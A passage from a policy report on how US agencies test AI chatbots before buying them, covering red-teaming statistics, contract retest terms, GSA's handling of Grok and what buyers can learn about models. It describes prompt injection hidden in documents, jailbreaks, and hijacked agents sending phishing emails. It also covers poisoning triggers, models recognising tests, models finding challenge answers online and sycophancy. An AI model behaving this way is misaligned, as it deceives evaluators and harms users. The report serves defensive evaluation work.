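Arawjo recommends an alternative called prediction-powered inference. It starts from the average of the human marks and adjusts it by how much the grader's marks on the whole test differ from its marks on the human-checked part. A good grader narrows the range, while a poor one has little effect. Arawjo also warns that close agreement between the grader and people doesn't justify skipping the correction. For many common measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

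An automated grader is more useful for finding rare failures. The agency could run it on 30,000 answers and have caseworkers check the 1,500 or so that it flags, which would take them about 50 hours. Because the grader misses a fifth of real failures, the agency would need about 37,500 answers to rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000.

### Attacks on the product

In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, one tester might pose as a caseworker and ask Chatbot B for a claimant's address. Another might upload a letter with hidden instructions to approve a claim. A public chatbot needs such tests because ordinary questions would almost never expose these weaknesses, but the results are easy to misread.

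If 40 of 200 attacks succeed, the 20% rate describes only those attacks, which the testers chose for their chance of working. It is not the share of Chatbot B's conversations that fail. Adding 200 feeble attacks might have lowered the rate to 10% with no change in the product. A clean result is just as hard to extend to everyday use. Kaur compared two well-known sets of attack prompts with about 9,000 real user queries and found the attack prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The attack prompts may be closer to what real attackers type, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

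Test results also depend on how many times each request is tried. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. They put 160 plain requests, with no clever attack, to an older Llama model 50 times each, at a setting that made its replies very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 replies counted as a success. In an earlier study, a single try had succeeded on 31% of the same requests. Some of the requests, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, were not harmful.

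To compare A and B this way, an agency should therefore use the same attacks, the same number of tries and the same definition of success for both. Even then, an attack that testers developed against A may not work as well on B, which would make B look safer than it is.

Counting attacks is often the wrong aim. One successful attempt to extract a claimant's address proves that it can happen, and the agency can refuse to sign until the vendor fixes the weakness. A failed attack can also be good evidence if the attackers are skilled. A team's whole campaign counts as one trial, however many messages the team sends. In an illustration by Kaur, a campaign would break 90% of unsafe products but only 10% of safe ones, so a failed campaign would cut the odds that the product is unsafe by a factor of nine. If an unsafe product fails once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one half as often, a fixed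 list would need about 4,400 prompts to provide equally strong evidence.

Almost nobody measures how skilled the attackers are. The agency could do this by first having its team attack a chatbot with known weaknesses, perhaps Chatbot B with its filters switched off. If the team can't break that chatbot, its failure to break the real product is very weak evidence that the product is secure. Testing the underlying model for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, requires specialists whom a benefits office is unlikely to have.

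### How long a pass lasts

Chatbot B's pass applies only to the version tested, with the same instructions, filters and documents, on the same host. A newer model, though usually more capable, may follow the integrator's instructions differently or refuse questions that the old one answered.

The agency can't retest after a change it doesn't know about, so for each kind of change, the contract has to require the vendor to notify the agency and give the agency the right to retest.

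| What changes | Term the contract needs | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| The underlying model or its version | Notice before the switch, with the old version available until the retest is over | All the questions, on both versions, and the attacks |
| Instructions, filters or settings | Notice and a record of each change | All the questions and the attacks, or a sample for minor edits |
| The host | Notice and the agency's consent | A sample of questions, and response times |
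| Features, such as reading uploaded letters | The right to keep a feature switched off | New questions and attacks written for it |
| Benefit rules or the agency's documents | Access for testing at short notice | Questions on the rules that changed |
| Complaints, once they pass an agreed number | A test on demand and a deadline for repairs | The topics people complained about |
| Nothing that the agency knows of | A test at fixed intervals, such as every six months | Fresh questions from recent cases |

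M-25-22 supports several of these terms, though it mostly encourages rather than requires them. It recommends quality assurance surveillance plans, which set out how an agency will check a contractor's work. Such a plan would be a natural place for the triggers. The memorandum also tells agencies to decide, where practicable, under what conditions they would stop using an AI system, and a failed retest could be one of them.

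After an update, a quick check of 100 questions would reliably detect only a drop of about ten points or more. To detect a drop from 93% back to 90%, the agency again needs about 610 questions, assuming that the old and new versions disagree as often as the two chatbots did. The questions should be new, since the vendor's servers have already received the old ones, so the old version has to stay available to answer them too. If the vendor has already switched it off, the agency can only compare the new version's score on new questions with the old version's score on old ones, which would take about 1,350 questions in each test.

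## Do agencies test before they buy, and do the results decide the purchase?

Some US agencies test AI before they buy it. GSA tests leading models for the whole government, and a few programmes have tried several vendors' products before committing to a large contract. The results have affected purchases unevenly. In the best-documented case, safety concerns kept Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, off GSA's own AI platform, while any agency could buy it for 42 cents under an agreement GSA had signed.

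### How GSA tests models for other agencies

In August 2025 GSA opened USAi, a website where federal staff can try AI models through a chat window or connect their own software to them. The first models came from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An agency that likes a model can keep using it there or buy it through the usual federal marketplace, according to FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies*. More than 25 agencies were using the platform by June 2026, and GSA planned to add another 16 by the end of the year (Bordoloi, 2026).

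GSA runs three evaluations before it admits a model: a safety check, which covers problems such as hate speech, a measure of how well the model answers questions, and red-teaming. The officials who described these checks to FedScoop gave no pass marks. They left some of the judgement to agency administrators, who can look at the results and decide which ones matter to them. One official said the "best" model might be the cheapest, the fastest, the easiest to use or the least biased.

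GSA approves models by family. Zach Whitman, its chief AI officer, said in FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate* that his staff would evaluate Grok 3 and Grok 4 together and give the results to a safety board, which would judge whether the family met its standards. This saves work when companies release new versions every few months, but two versions can behave quite differently, so a pass for one is weak evidence about the next. However, GSA officials told GAO that they run leading models through the same tests over time, partly to learn whether a new version justifies its often much higher price.

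The most useful part of the method is that it varies the system prompt, the standing instructions that an application gives a model before a user types anything. Whitman's team runs each model without a system prompt, then with an ordinary one, and then with a "negative" one, presumably written to push the model towards bad behaviour. To take invented figures, a model might answer 5% of provocative questions with slurs when it has no system prompt, 0.2% with an ordinary one and 40% with a negative one. An agency that writes its own system prompt might accept that model, but one buying a finished chatbot would want to know what the integrator had written and whether a user could override it.

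Most buyers can't run this comparison, because they send their questions through an application whose instructions they can't change. GSA can, because it reaches commercial models through cloud services and builds the surrounding application itself. It also shares the results. In *AI strategies and compliance plan* (Whitman, 2025), GSA promised agencies a console for running standard tests on several models side by side and exporting the data for internal reviews or outside audits.

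A test on USAi still describes a model in GSA's own set-up, not the chatbot that an integrator might build on it. GSA's recent sales pitch may make that easier to forget. Since September 2026 agencies have had to pay a platform fee plus the cost of their usage (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*). In October Ryan Palmer, who leads GSA's AI architecture, argued that the service was worth paying for because GSA handles the "boring" work of acquisition and testing, so that agency teams can "rapidly turn the key". He also said that rapid progress in AI can make lengthy trials moot (FedScoop, 2026, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*). He has a point about long pilots, since a model may be obsolete before the pilot ends, but that is a poor reason to skip a short test of the product an agency will use.

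### What CAISSI agreed to supply

On 18 March 2026 the federal testing centre now called CAISSI announced an agreement to help GSA evaluate models for USAi. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the centre would supply methods for measuring performance, security and functionality in federal workers' real tasks. The two bodies would also develop guidelines for assessing systems before deployment and tools for measuring them afterwards. GSA said in its own announcement that CAISSI would help it choose and interpret benchmarks, and it promised other agencies clear guidelines and checklists.

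CAISI provides the measuring methods, while GSA runs the tests and decides which models to admit. Neither announcement gives CAISI a say in that decision. This arrangement is probably sensible, because GSA knows more about federal office work, but it means agencies can use a model without approval from the government's most specialised testers.

By early December 2026, GSA and CAISSI did not appear to have published any of the promised guidelines or checklists. NIST's draft guide to automated benchmarks came out in January, before the agreement. The checklists would have been most useful in the spring, because agencies had to document their tests of high-impact AI by 3 April, 16 days after the agreement became public. Whitman's plan of September 2025 had already mentioned preparations for joint evaluations with NIST and the federal cybersecurity agency, which would let agencies use government-wide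 safety tests in their own work. An agency awarding a contract this winter will probably have to design its test without the promised guidelines or checklists.

### How Grok entered government

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic and pro-Hitler posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Someone had apparently added an instruction to its system prompt telling it to "not shy away" from certain claims. xAI removed the instruction and apologised, blaming an update to its code. That same month, xAI launched a product suite called Grok for Government, and the Pentagon awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, along with similar ones for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

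In August GSA announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and USAi opened without Grok. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* cites a Wired report that xAI had been about to get a similar agreement when the plan fell through, and that two of Wired's sources believed the hateful posts were the reason. GSA did not confirm this. It said that the pace of approvals depended on each company's readiness and on GSA's own standards, and that a model's absence was not "a final determination".

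GSA's AI safety team was meanwhile testing Grok 3 and Grok 4. The team tried to reproduce the reported failures, looked for systematic bias and tried to find the cause. It gave its results to the office of the chief data officer, a post Whitman also held, and the office concluded that agencies could use Grok 4 within the team's guidelines. A GSA official gave this account in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* and said the agency was still monitoring the model and running safety benchmarks.

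The agreement followed in September 2025. GSA announced that any federal agency could have Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for 42 cents until March 2027, and that xAI would send engineers to help agencies use them. *GSA's Grok Agreement Invites Chaos, Bias, and National Security Risks*, published the same day by the advocacy group Public Citizen, demanded that the government reverse the decision. It argued that Grok did not meet the government's standards of accuracy and neutrality, and cited Senate testimony in which, by its account, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had said that Grok violated the president's order against "woke AI". In a letter to OMB, Public Citizen also asked the government to publish any safety tests and red-teaming results as a condition of continuing to buy the chatbot. Publication would have let outsiders check the claim that Grok 4 had met GSA's guidelines.

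Despite the agreement, GSA did not add Grok to USAi because GSA was still running internal safety tests, according to Fast Company's *Trump administration has yet to implement Elon Musk's Grok*. GSA had also drafted instructions to remain neutral and never knowingly deceive a user, which government workers could give to chatbots.

The testers' later findings became public in February 2026, when The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) described a GSA report that had circulated among the agency's top officials. According to the report, Grok's safety failures went beyond rare cases and reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". Futurism's summary of the newspaper's reporting says that GSA's testers considered Grok too sycophantic and too easy to manipulate, and that the concerns reached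 the agency's head, Ed Forst. Around the same time, GSA officials were told to put xAI's logo on USAi. They did so, although visitors still couldn't use Grok there.

Officials elsewhere had reached similar conclusions. The Wall Street Journal reported that the National Security Agency, in a classified review in November 2024, found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with other models, including Anthropic's Claude. The newspaper said the finding deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. The Pentagon's head of responsible AI had circulated memos about Grok's safety, and stepped down in February partly because he felt safety had become an afterthought. The newspaper relied mostly on unnamed people familiar with these events. GSA's Josh Gruenbaum said the agency had followed its established procedures and stood by its decision to keep xAI "on schedule", apparently referring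 to the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's catalogue of preapproved vendors. A Pentagon spokesman said the department looked forward to deploying Grok very soon.

Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defence secretary to ask whether the Pentagon had put Grok through its usual test and evaluation process before reportedly deciding to allow it onto classified systems. She also asked whether the Pentagon had made xAI fix the problems that GSA and the National Security Agency had found. By May 2026, xAI was one of seven companies deploying their models on the Pentagon's classified networks.

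Civilian agencies had made little use of Grok by then. Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026) counted more than 400 entries that named a vendor in the government's 2025 inventory of AI uses. Three involved Grok or xAI, compared with 234 for products based on OpenAI's models, 33 for Google's and 26 for Anthropic's. The three Grok or xAI entries were limited tests or pilots at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Election Assistance Commission.

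Grok may since have reached more users. In September 2026 Musk shared a post announcing that the chatbot was helping to power America.gov, a new government AI website, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok is now powering America.gov, the U.S. government's new AI hub* (2026). The article's only source was that post, so Grok's exact role is uncertain.

### What the tests found and what decided access

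GSA says testing came before the agreement. The dates fit this account, and it doesn't necessarily conflict with the report that surfaced in February. The September conclusion was that agencies could use Grok 4 within certain guidelines. The later report criticised "unguarded configurations", which probably means Grok running without protective instructions or filters. A model could easily do well with a careful system prompt and badly without one. The two findings might also cover different versions, or the first tests might have been too lenient. Nobody outside the government can tell which explanation is right, because GSA has published neither the scores nor the guidelines.

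If the problem was that Grok was used without safeguards, GSA made an odd choice. It kept Grok off USAi, where it could have added its own instructions and monitored the results, but let agencies buy the model directly, which left each one to arrange its own safeguards. An agency with skilled engineers could do this, but a small commission that bought Grok for 42 cents and had no AI staff might not know that safeguards were needed.

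The tests therefore seem to have kept Grok off USAi, but they had no comparable effect on the 42-cent agreement, which stayed open after the testers' report circulated. People who spoke to The Wall Street Journal said safety concerns were largely why Grok stayed off USAi, and GSA's testers evidently had enough influence to keep it off despite the instruction to display xAI's logo.

At the Pentagon, other considerations appear to have mattered more than test results. xAI agreed to let the military use its model, Grok, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused, and the administration later blacklisted its model, Claude, which the National Security Agency's reviewers had found less worrying than Grok. A judge ruled the ban unlawful. Some officials also found Grok's faults useful for imitating an adversary in war games. A buyer can reasonably accept a model for one job after a test has shown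 it to be unsafe for another, but only if the contract or the system's design restricts the model to the first job.

The low number of civilian uses is weak evidence that agencies were heeding the warnings. The inventory covers 2025, and the agreement was only about three months old at the end of that year. Microsoft's Copilot, which runs on OpenAI's models, was already part of the office software that many agencies used. Reuters notes that the records exclude the Pentagon, many agencies left the AI service's name blank, and agencies disagreed about what counted as a use. One Pentagon source gave a simpler reason for preferring other chatbots, saying Grok was "just not the best model out there".

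Reuters did find one case in which an agency apparently turned down an AI vendor because its system fell short. In April 2026 the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) rejected xAI's offer to build it a product based on Grok. A person who knew about the bid said the chatbot had not met the department's requirements. It is unclear whether VA learned this from its own test or from xAI's proposal.

A safety standard that rejected a model for a single dangerous answer would also have excluded Grok's competitors. In November 2026 GAO tested the four best-known American chatbots, Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and found that all four gave information that could help someone carry out a terrorist attack, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). One such failure from each doesn't make them equally unsafe, because their failure rates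 may differ widely. A buyer would do better to compare how often each one fails under the same conditions and to publish the highest failure rate it will accept.

### Thirteen ordinary purchases

Most federal AI attracts far less attention than Grok, and GAO's April 2026 audit is the best account of how agencies buy it. Between October 2024 and April 2026, the auditors studied 13 AI purchases at the Department of Defense, the Department of Homeland Security, VA and GSA. They read 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed the officials who worked on them. They also interviewed officials at the Department of Commerce, NIST's parent department, about problems with buying AI.

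GAO chose the 13 for their variety, so they can't be used to estimate a government-wide percentage. It also did not report how many of the products an agency had tested before the award. The agencies signed all 44 contracts and agreements between September 2018 and February 2025, before OMB issued M-25-22, so the audit is better evidence of the practices OMB set out to change than of whether agencies follow the new rule.

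Officials from all five agencies told the auditors that they had trouble choosing ways to test AI before and after an award. NIST officials said that well-defined, universal AI tests do not exist yet because AI services vary so much. All five agencies were also short of experts such as data scientists and software engineers. At VA, the team buying software to help assess veterans' benefit claims struggled to write effective criteria for choosing a vendor because it lacked technical expertise. A team that can't say what a good claims tool does has no basis for scoring one, and it can't easily use a test result to choose a vendor if the result matches none of the published criteria.

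Several of the 13 cases show what agencies did with the information they had.

| Purchase | What officials learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| SoKat, VA software that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts | It wasn't enough of an improvement on existing tools to justify the extra cost | Retired it in January 2023, before it went into production |
| Software for assessing disaster damage from aerial images, at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) | It struggled to tell different types of dwelling apart | Kept the vendor for another 12 months, then reported the tool retired by February 2026 |
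| Maven, a Pentagon programme that looks for potential targets in images | Early contracts lacked the requirements needed to hold vendors to account | Gave several vendors small contracts as a trial before making larger commitments |
| AI targeting for the Army's XM-30 combat vehicle | One proposal would have cost about $300,000 per vehicle per year in licence fees | Rejected the proposal |

VA stopped SoKat before the software could affect any veterans, so VA's evaluation did influence the outcome. But VA had already awarded a contract to a single vendor, after looking at other products during market research. Testing SoKat against VA's existing tools on old survey answers might have led to the same conclusion sooner and at lower cost. The officials then recorded none of what they had learned, although VA had several other AI purchases related to suicide prevention under way.

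FEMA's case is less clear-cut. Keeping the vendor could have been reasonable, because software that quickly finds wrecked buildings may be worth having even if it confuses a mobile home with a house. FEMA officials told the vendor about the problem but did not document it. They also expected the software to be less accurate in regions that looked different from its training images. Colleagues using the same contract after a disaster elsewhere could have relied on the damage estimates without knowing about either weakness.

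Maven is the best example of a buyer using trials to guide later purchases. The Pentagon wanted the technology as quickly as possible, so it first funded Maven without well-defined requirements, and officials found they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. In later rounds they paid for small trials and wrote performance requirements into the contracts that followed. Paid trials cost more than the unpaid prototypes that a British department can ask for, but they make it easier for small companies to take part. They also let the buyer drop a vendor after a poor trial without abandoning the whole programme.

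The Army refused because licences for the whole fleet would have cost more than $500 million a year, not because of accuracy. Any official could understand that figure without a data scientist, but an error rate is harder to act on unless somebody has decided beforehand how much error is too much.

### What the inventories can't settle

According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*, the number of agencies reporting AI uses in the federal inventories rose from 21 in 2023 to 41 in 2025. The 41 included 11 small agencies that had not taken part in 2023. Those 11 accounted for only 2% of the uses reported in 2025, while five large agencies had accounted for more than half over the previous three years, as Fortune (2026) reported from the same research.

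These records are a poor guide to testing before purchase, because agencies compile them by use rather than by contract. A tool that an agency tested before buying could look the same in them as one it tested afterward. A product that an agency tested and rejected may not appear at all, so counting only the tools in use could miss the cases where testing had the greatest effect.

Counts of waivers are just as hard to interpret, because an agency doesn't need a waiver for a use it has decided isn't high-impact. An agency with no waivers may have tested everything carefully, or it may have classified its riskiest tools as not high-impact. An auditor would have to read the agency's reasons for its classifications as well as its list of waivers to tell which.

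### Weak rules, missing staff or haste?

Officials often blame the time that federal purchasing takes. Senior leaders at VA told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, including up to a year for approvals, and that agencies buying at this pace are no longer buying innovation. Deadlines also pushed FEMA officials into the existing contract that ruled out later tests of their planning tool. The complaint about time is fair, and a rule that only added steps could make the problem worse.

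Testing probably accounts for little of the delay. The comparison of two benefits chatbots used 610 questions. If a caseworker needs 15 minutes to write each question and its answer, and two minutes to mark each chatbot's reply, the job takes about 190 hours, which is roughly five weeks for one person or less than two weeks for three. That is a small part of a two-year purchase, and an agency could write the questions while it waited for approvals.

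The White House wants agencies to adopt AI quickly, and GSA presented both the 42-cent agreement and its partnership with CAISI as ways to speed up adoption. Under this political and managerial pressure, a test that delays a launch can look like a failure by the testing team. The departure of the Pentagon's responsible AI chief suggests that this happened there, though the account of his reasons comes from anonymous press sources. His public statement praised his team and mentioned "impossible situations" without naming Grok.

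A shortage of skilled staff explains more of the ordinary cases. It came up at every agency GAO interviewed, and Brookings' researchers found that it had slowed AI adoption. The shortage is an argument for central services such as USAi, since one team of testers at GSA can serve dozens of agencies. But the shortage doesn't explain the Grok case, where GSA had a safety team, a testing method and, if press accounts are right, a report full of evidence, and the agreement still remained open.

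The rules may explain this. M-25-22 doesn't require agencies to consider pre-award test results when they decide what to buy, and even the duty to test is easy to read as optional. In its summary of the memorandum, GAO listed testing before the award among the things that agencies "are encouraged to" do. If federal auditors read it that way, a hurried contracting officer probably will too. According to Whitman, GSA's own policy does require independent evaluation plans and real-world test results for its high-impact uses, but only before deployment, when the contract may already be in place.

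Officials at the four agencies told the auditors they hadn't systematically recorded what they learned from buying AI because their departments' policies didn't require it. They also said they had been left to work out how to buy AI on their own and would welcome contract terms that other agencies had already tried. GAO recommended that each agency start collecting these lessons, including useful contract clauses, and submit them to a shared repository run by GSA. All four agreed, and Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026. Other FEMA teams would have learned about the problems with the damage software from a good repository. But none of the four recommendations would require an agency to test a product before signing a contract or to reject one that failed.

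## What can a buyer's test reveal about the underlying model?

GSA could compare Grok with and without protective instructions because it built the surrounding application. Most agencies access a model only through a finished product, and how much they can learn about it depends on which risk they are testing for.

| Risk | Can a customer see it? | What it takes to learn more |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | Usually | More questions, and staff who know the rules |
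| Bias | Usually | Paired questions, in every language the public uses |
| Leaks of data the agency supplied | Usually | Invented records, and attempts to extract them |
| Obedience to instructions hidden in documents | Usually | Attacks tailored to the product |
| Weak refusals | Usually | Disguised requests as well as blunt ones |
| Dangerous scientific knowledge | Partly | Scientists to write the questions and judge the answers |
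| Skill at cyberattacks | Partly | Simulated networks, and a version of the model without filters |
| Planted triggers | Hardly | The weights and training data, and even then a good deal of luck |
| Training history | Hardly | The developer's records |
| Behaviour that changes when the model recognises a test | Hardly | Samples of live use, and access to the model's internal workings |
| Unreleased models | No | The developer's permission |

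### Faults that show in the answers

An agency can usually find a fault that appears in the output, that its staff can recognise, and that occurs often enough to show up in the answers to a few hundred questions. Wrong advice about housing benefit meets all three conditions. To look for leaks, the agency can load records of invented claimants, including their addresses, and then try to get the chatbot to reveal them.

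A buyer's test can also reveal bias, but only in the languages and subjects it covers. In November 2025 the American testing centre, then called CAISI, evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI found that the model's answers were heavily censored in Chinese but not in English, Spanish or Arabic, so a buyer who tested it only in English would have missed the censorship. *Hawkish AI?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, examines foreign policy bias in DeepSeek's model and recommends that national security bodies test models on scenarios from their own work. A benefits office could test and approve the same model without encountering this bias.

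An application that reads letters or emails may obey instructions hidden in them. CAISI tested for this in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by running the open-weight Chinese model as an assistant in a simulated office and hiding attacks in its emails, calendar entries and documents. For each combination of malicious task and hiding place, the testers chose the most effective of 31 publicly available attacks, and none of these hijacked GLM-5.2. They also used an automated system that searches for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 held out longer against this system than other open-weight models did, but not as long as closed American ones. A buyer who tested only with the public attacks would have missed this weakness.

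Refusals depend just as much on how the tester words the request. CAISI sent 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks to GLM-5.2, which refused most of them, even when the testers added the best of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack on real software and had no openly malicious wording.

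### Dangerous knowledge and skill at hacking

A caseworker who asks a chatbot for a poison recipe can see whether it refuses, but if it answers, she can't tell whether the recipe would work. Only a chemist could judge that, and a benefits office has no chemists. The office also probably shouldn't keep a file of correct recipes to check against.

DualChem is a public attempt at this kind of test. The testing company Scale AI built the benchmark with CAISSI and released it on 28 October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that experts selected its 600 questions on molecular design, synthesis procedures and other topics, and that evaluators with doctorates reviewed them. DualChem asks realistic questions with more than one possible use, such as how to carry out a process that could yield either a useful material or a harmful one. Scale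 says that existing benchmarks had focused on openly harmful requests.

Scale ran about 30 leading models on the questions. Models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. Sampling error on any one model's score is about four points either way. Models usually answered even when they had flagged a question as potentially dual-use. The researchers expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

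A model isn't always wrong to answer, since a government chemist needs help with many questions that a poisoner might also ask. The lack of a link between a question's risk and whether the model refuses it is more worrying, because it gives buyers little reason to expect a model to refuse the dangerous questions in particular. The accuracy figure is harder to interpret, because a model that is right half the time could get a novice through the easy steps or give wrong answers that ruin the batch.

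Scale's researchers say they study uplift, or how much a model adds to what a person could already do. A set of questions measures uplift only indirectly. To measure it directly, researchers have to give people a task with and without the model and compare how far they get. CAISSI is still working on methods. Its draft guide, released on 24 November, is open for comment until 22 February, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

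DualChem improves on CAISI's biology test for GLM-5.2, which scored how readily the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive questions than the American models did, but some of its detail may have been nonsense. Scale withholds DualChem's questions, so an agency probably can't run the test on a chatbot it is considering and has to rely on scores for the underlying model.

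In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested the hacking skill of Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model, on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so a tester who tried once would probably have concluded that it couldn't. The network had no defenders, so the result is a poor guide to attacks on a well-run organisation.

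Test scores can overstate a model's skill, even when specialists run the tests. When CAISI read the transcripts from an older set of 40 hacking challenges, it found three cases of OpenAI's GPT-5 solving a challenge by finding the answer online, and one case of OpenAI's o3 doing the same. A buyer who sees only the total score would count those solutions as hacking skill.

### What leaves little trace

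A model with a planted trigger acts normally until someone uses a particular word or phrase, which makes it misbehave. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that about 250 poisoned training documents were enough to make models produce gibberish when the trigger appeared, whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. These models were small and the misbehaviour was harmless, so the result doesn't show that anyone has planted a dangerous trigger in a commercial product. But a buyer couldn't rule one out, because ordinary test questions would almost never contain the trigger.

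A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, found that leading models could tell test conversations from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people could. This doesn't prove that models act on that ability, but an agency that sees only good behaviour during a trial can't tell whether the model behaved well because it recognised the test. Sending realistic questions through ordinary accounts reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

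A model's test scores can hint at how it was trained. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on a public set of software problems, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. One possible explanation for the wider gap is that GLM-5.2's training data contained the public problems or very similar ones. GLM-5.2 may also be worse at the different skill PortBench tests, which is translating whole programs between programming languages. Training records from its developer, Z.ai, could settle the question, but a customer won't see them.

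Customers can't query unreleased models at all, even one that a vendor plans to put under the agency's chatbot halfway through the contract.

### Filters between the buyer and the model

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.

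CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights rather than through the company's own service, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports. Its results therefore describe the models without added safeguards. If an integrator put the same model into a benefits chatbot with a filter that stopped 95% of harmful answers, the buying agency's testers would see about 4.7% get through (0.94 × 0.05) and might conclude that the model was safer than its American rivals. The model would still be just as vulnerable if an attacker got around the filter or another agency ran it without one.

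The American scores can also include the effect of filters. When CAISI tested refusals and hijacking for its GLM-5.2 report, it left on the American companies' system-level safeguards, which are protections outside the model, such as programs that screen requests. CAISI added none to the Chinese models, because an organisation that downloads the weights gets none. This fairly compares what each user would receive, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from the models themselves.

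For capability tests, however, CAISI used versions of the American models with those safeguards switched off, because a refusal can look like a lack of skill. Ordinary customers usually can't get such versions. If an agency asked a commercial chatbot to break into a test server and it refused, the agency would learn about the safeguards but almost nothing about what the model could do without them.

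A well-behaved model can also end up in a dangerous product. Suppose a benefits office chooses the model that best resists hidden instructions, then lets a chatbot built on it read every claimant's file and send email to anyone. One successful attack could expose thousands of people's records. A chatbot that used a weaker model but could read only public leaflets would have no claimant data to leak, yet tests of the model alone would favour the first chatbot.

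An agency can investigate inexpensively whether the model or the application built on it is at fault by opening an ordinary account with the model's developer or a cloud host and sending the failed questions straight to the model. If the wrong answers persist without the integrator's instructions and documents, the model is the likelier cause. If they disappear, the agency should look at the application first. The account has to use the same version of the model as the application, which the integrator may need to confirm.

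### How buyers can use the reports on Chinese models

The American centre's reports on Chinese models are probably the most useful public results for a government thinking of running an open-weight model itself. The government can download the same weights that the centre tested, which come without filters.

A buyer's tests are a good check on vendor documentation. DeepSeek's own figures suggested that its V4 Pro model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) put the lag at about eight months, based partly on private tests. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks beforehand, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to make sure it was running the model properly.

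To combine results from many benchmarks, CAISI uses a form of item response theory, which comes from the study of school exams. Each model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model gets the question right is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A computer finds the values that best fit all the results at once. On the centre's scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on a given task are about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's (10 to the power 460/400). On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

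An agency needs a model that is good at a particular task, and average ability can hide large differences between tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests but lost by 16 points on PortBench. None of the benchmarks covers advice to claimants. Small gaps between scores also deserve little weight. CAISI's own report gave GLM-5.2 21% on a test of building software attacks, and about two weeks later the joint report on Kimi K3 gave GLM-5.2 24% on the same benchmark.

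Politics affects which models CAISI writes about. President Trump told it in his AI Action Plan to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and the commerce secretary responded to the 2025 results by declaring that "American AI dominates". A sceptical foreign official would still find it hard to dismiss the whole series as advertising, because CAISI later found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 potentially harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. The bigger limitation is that there are no equally full public reports on the safeguards of each new American model, even though many governments are more likely to buy American models.

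### What the American government sees first

CAISI gets its unusual access through agreements with developers. In May 2026 it made new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and it had already renegotiated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. These agreements allow evaluations before and after a model's public release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

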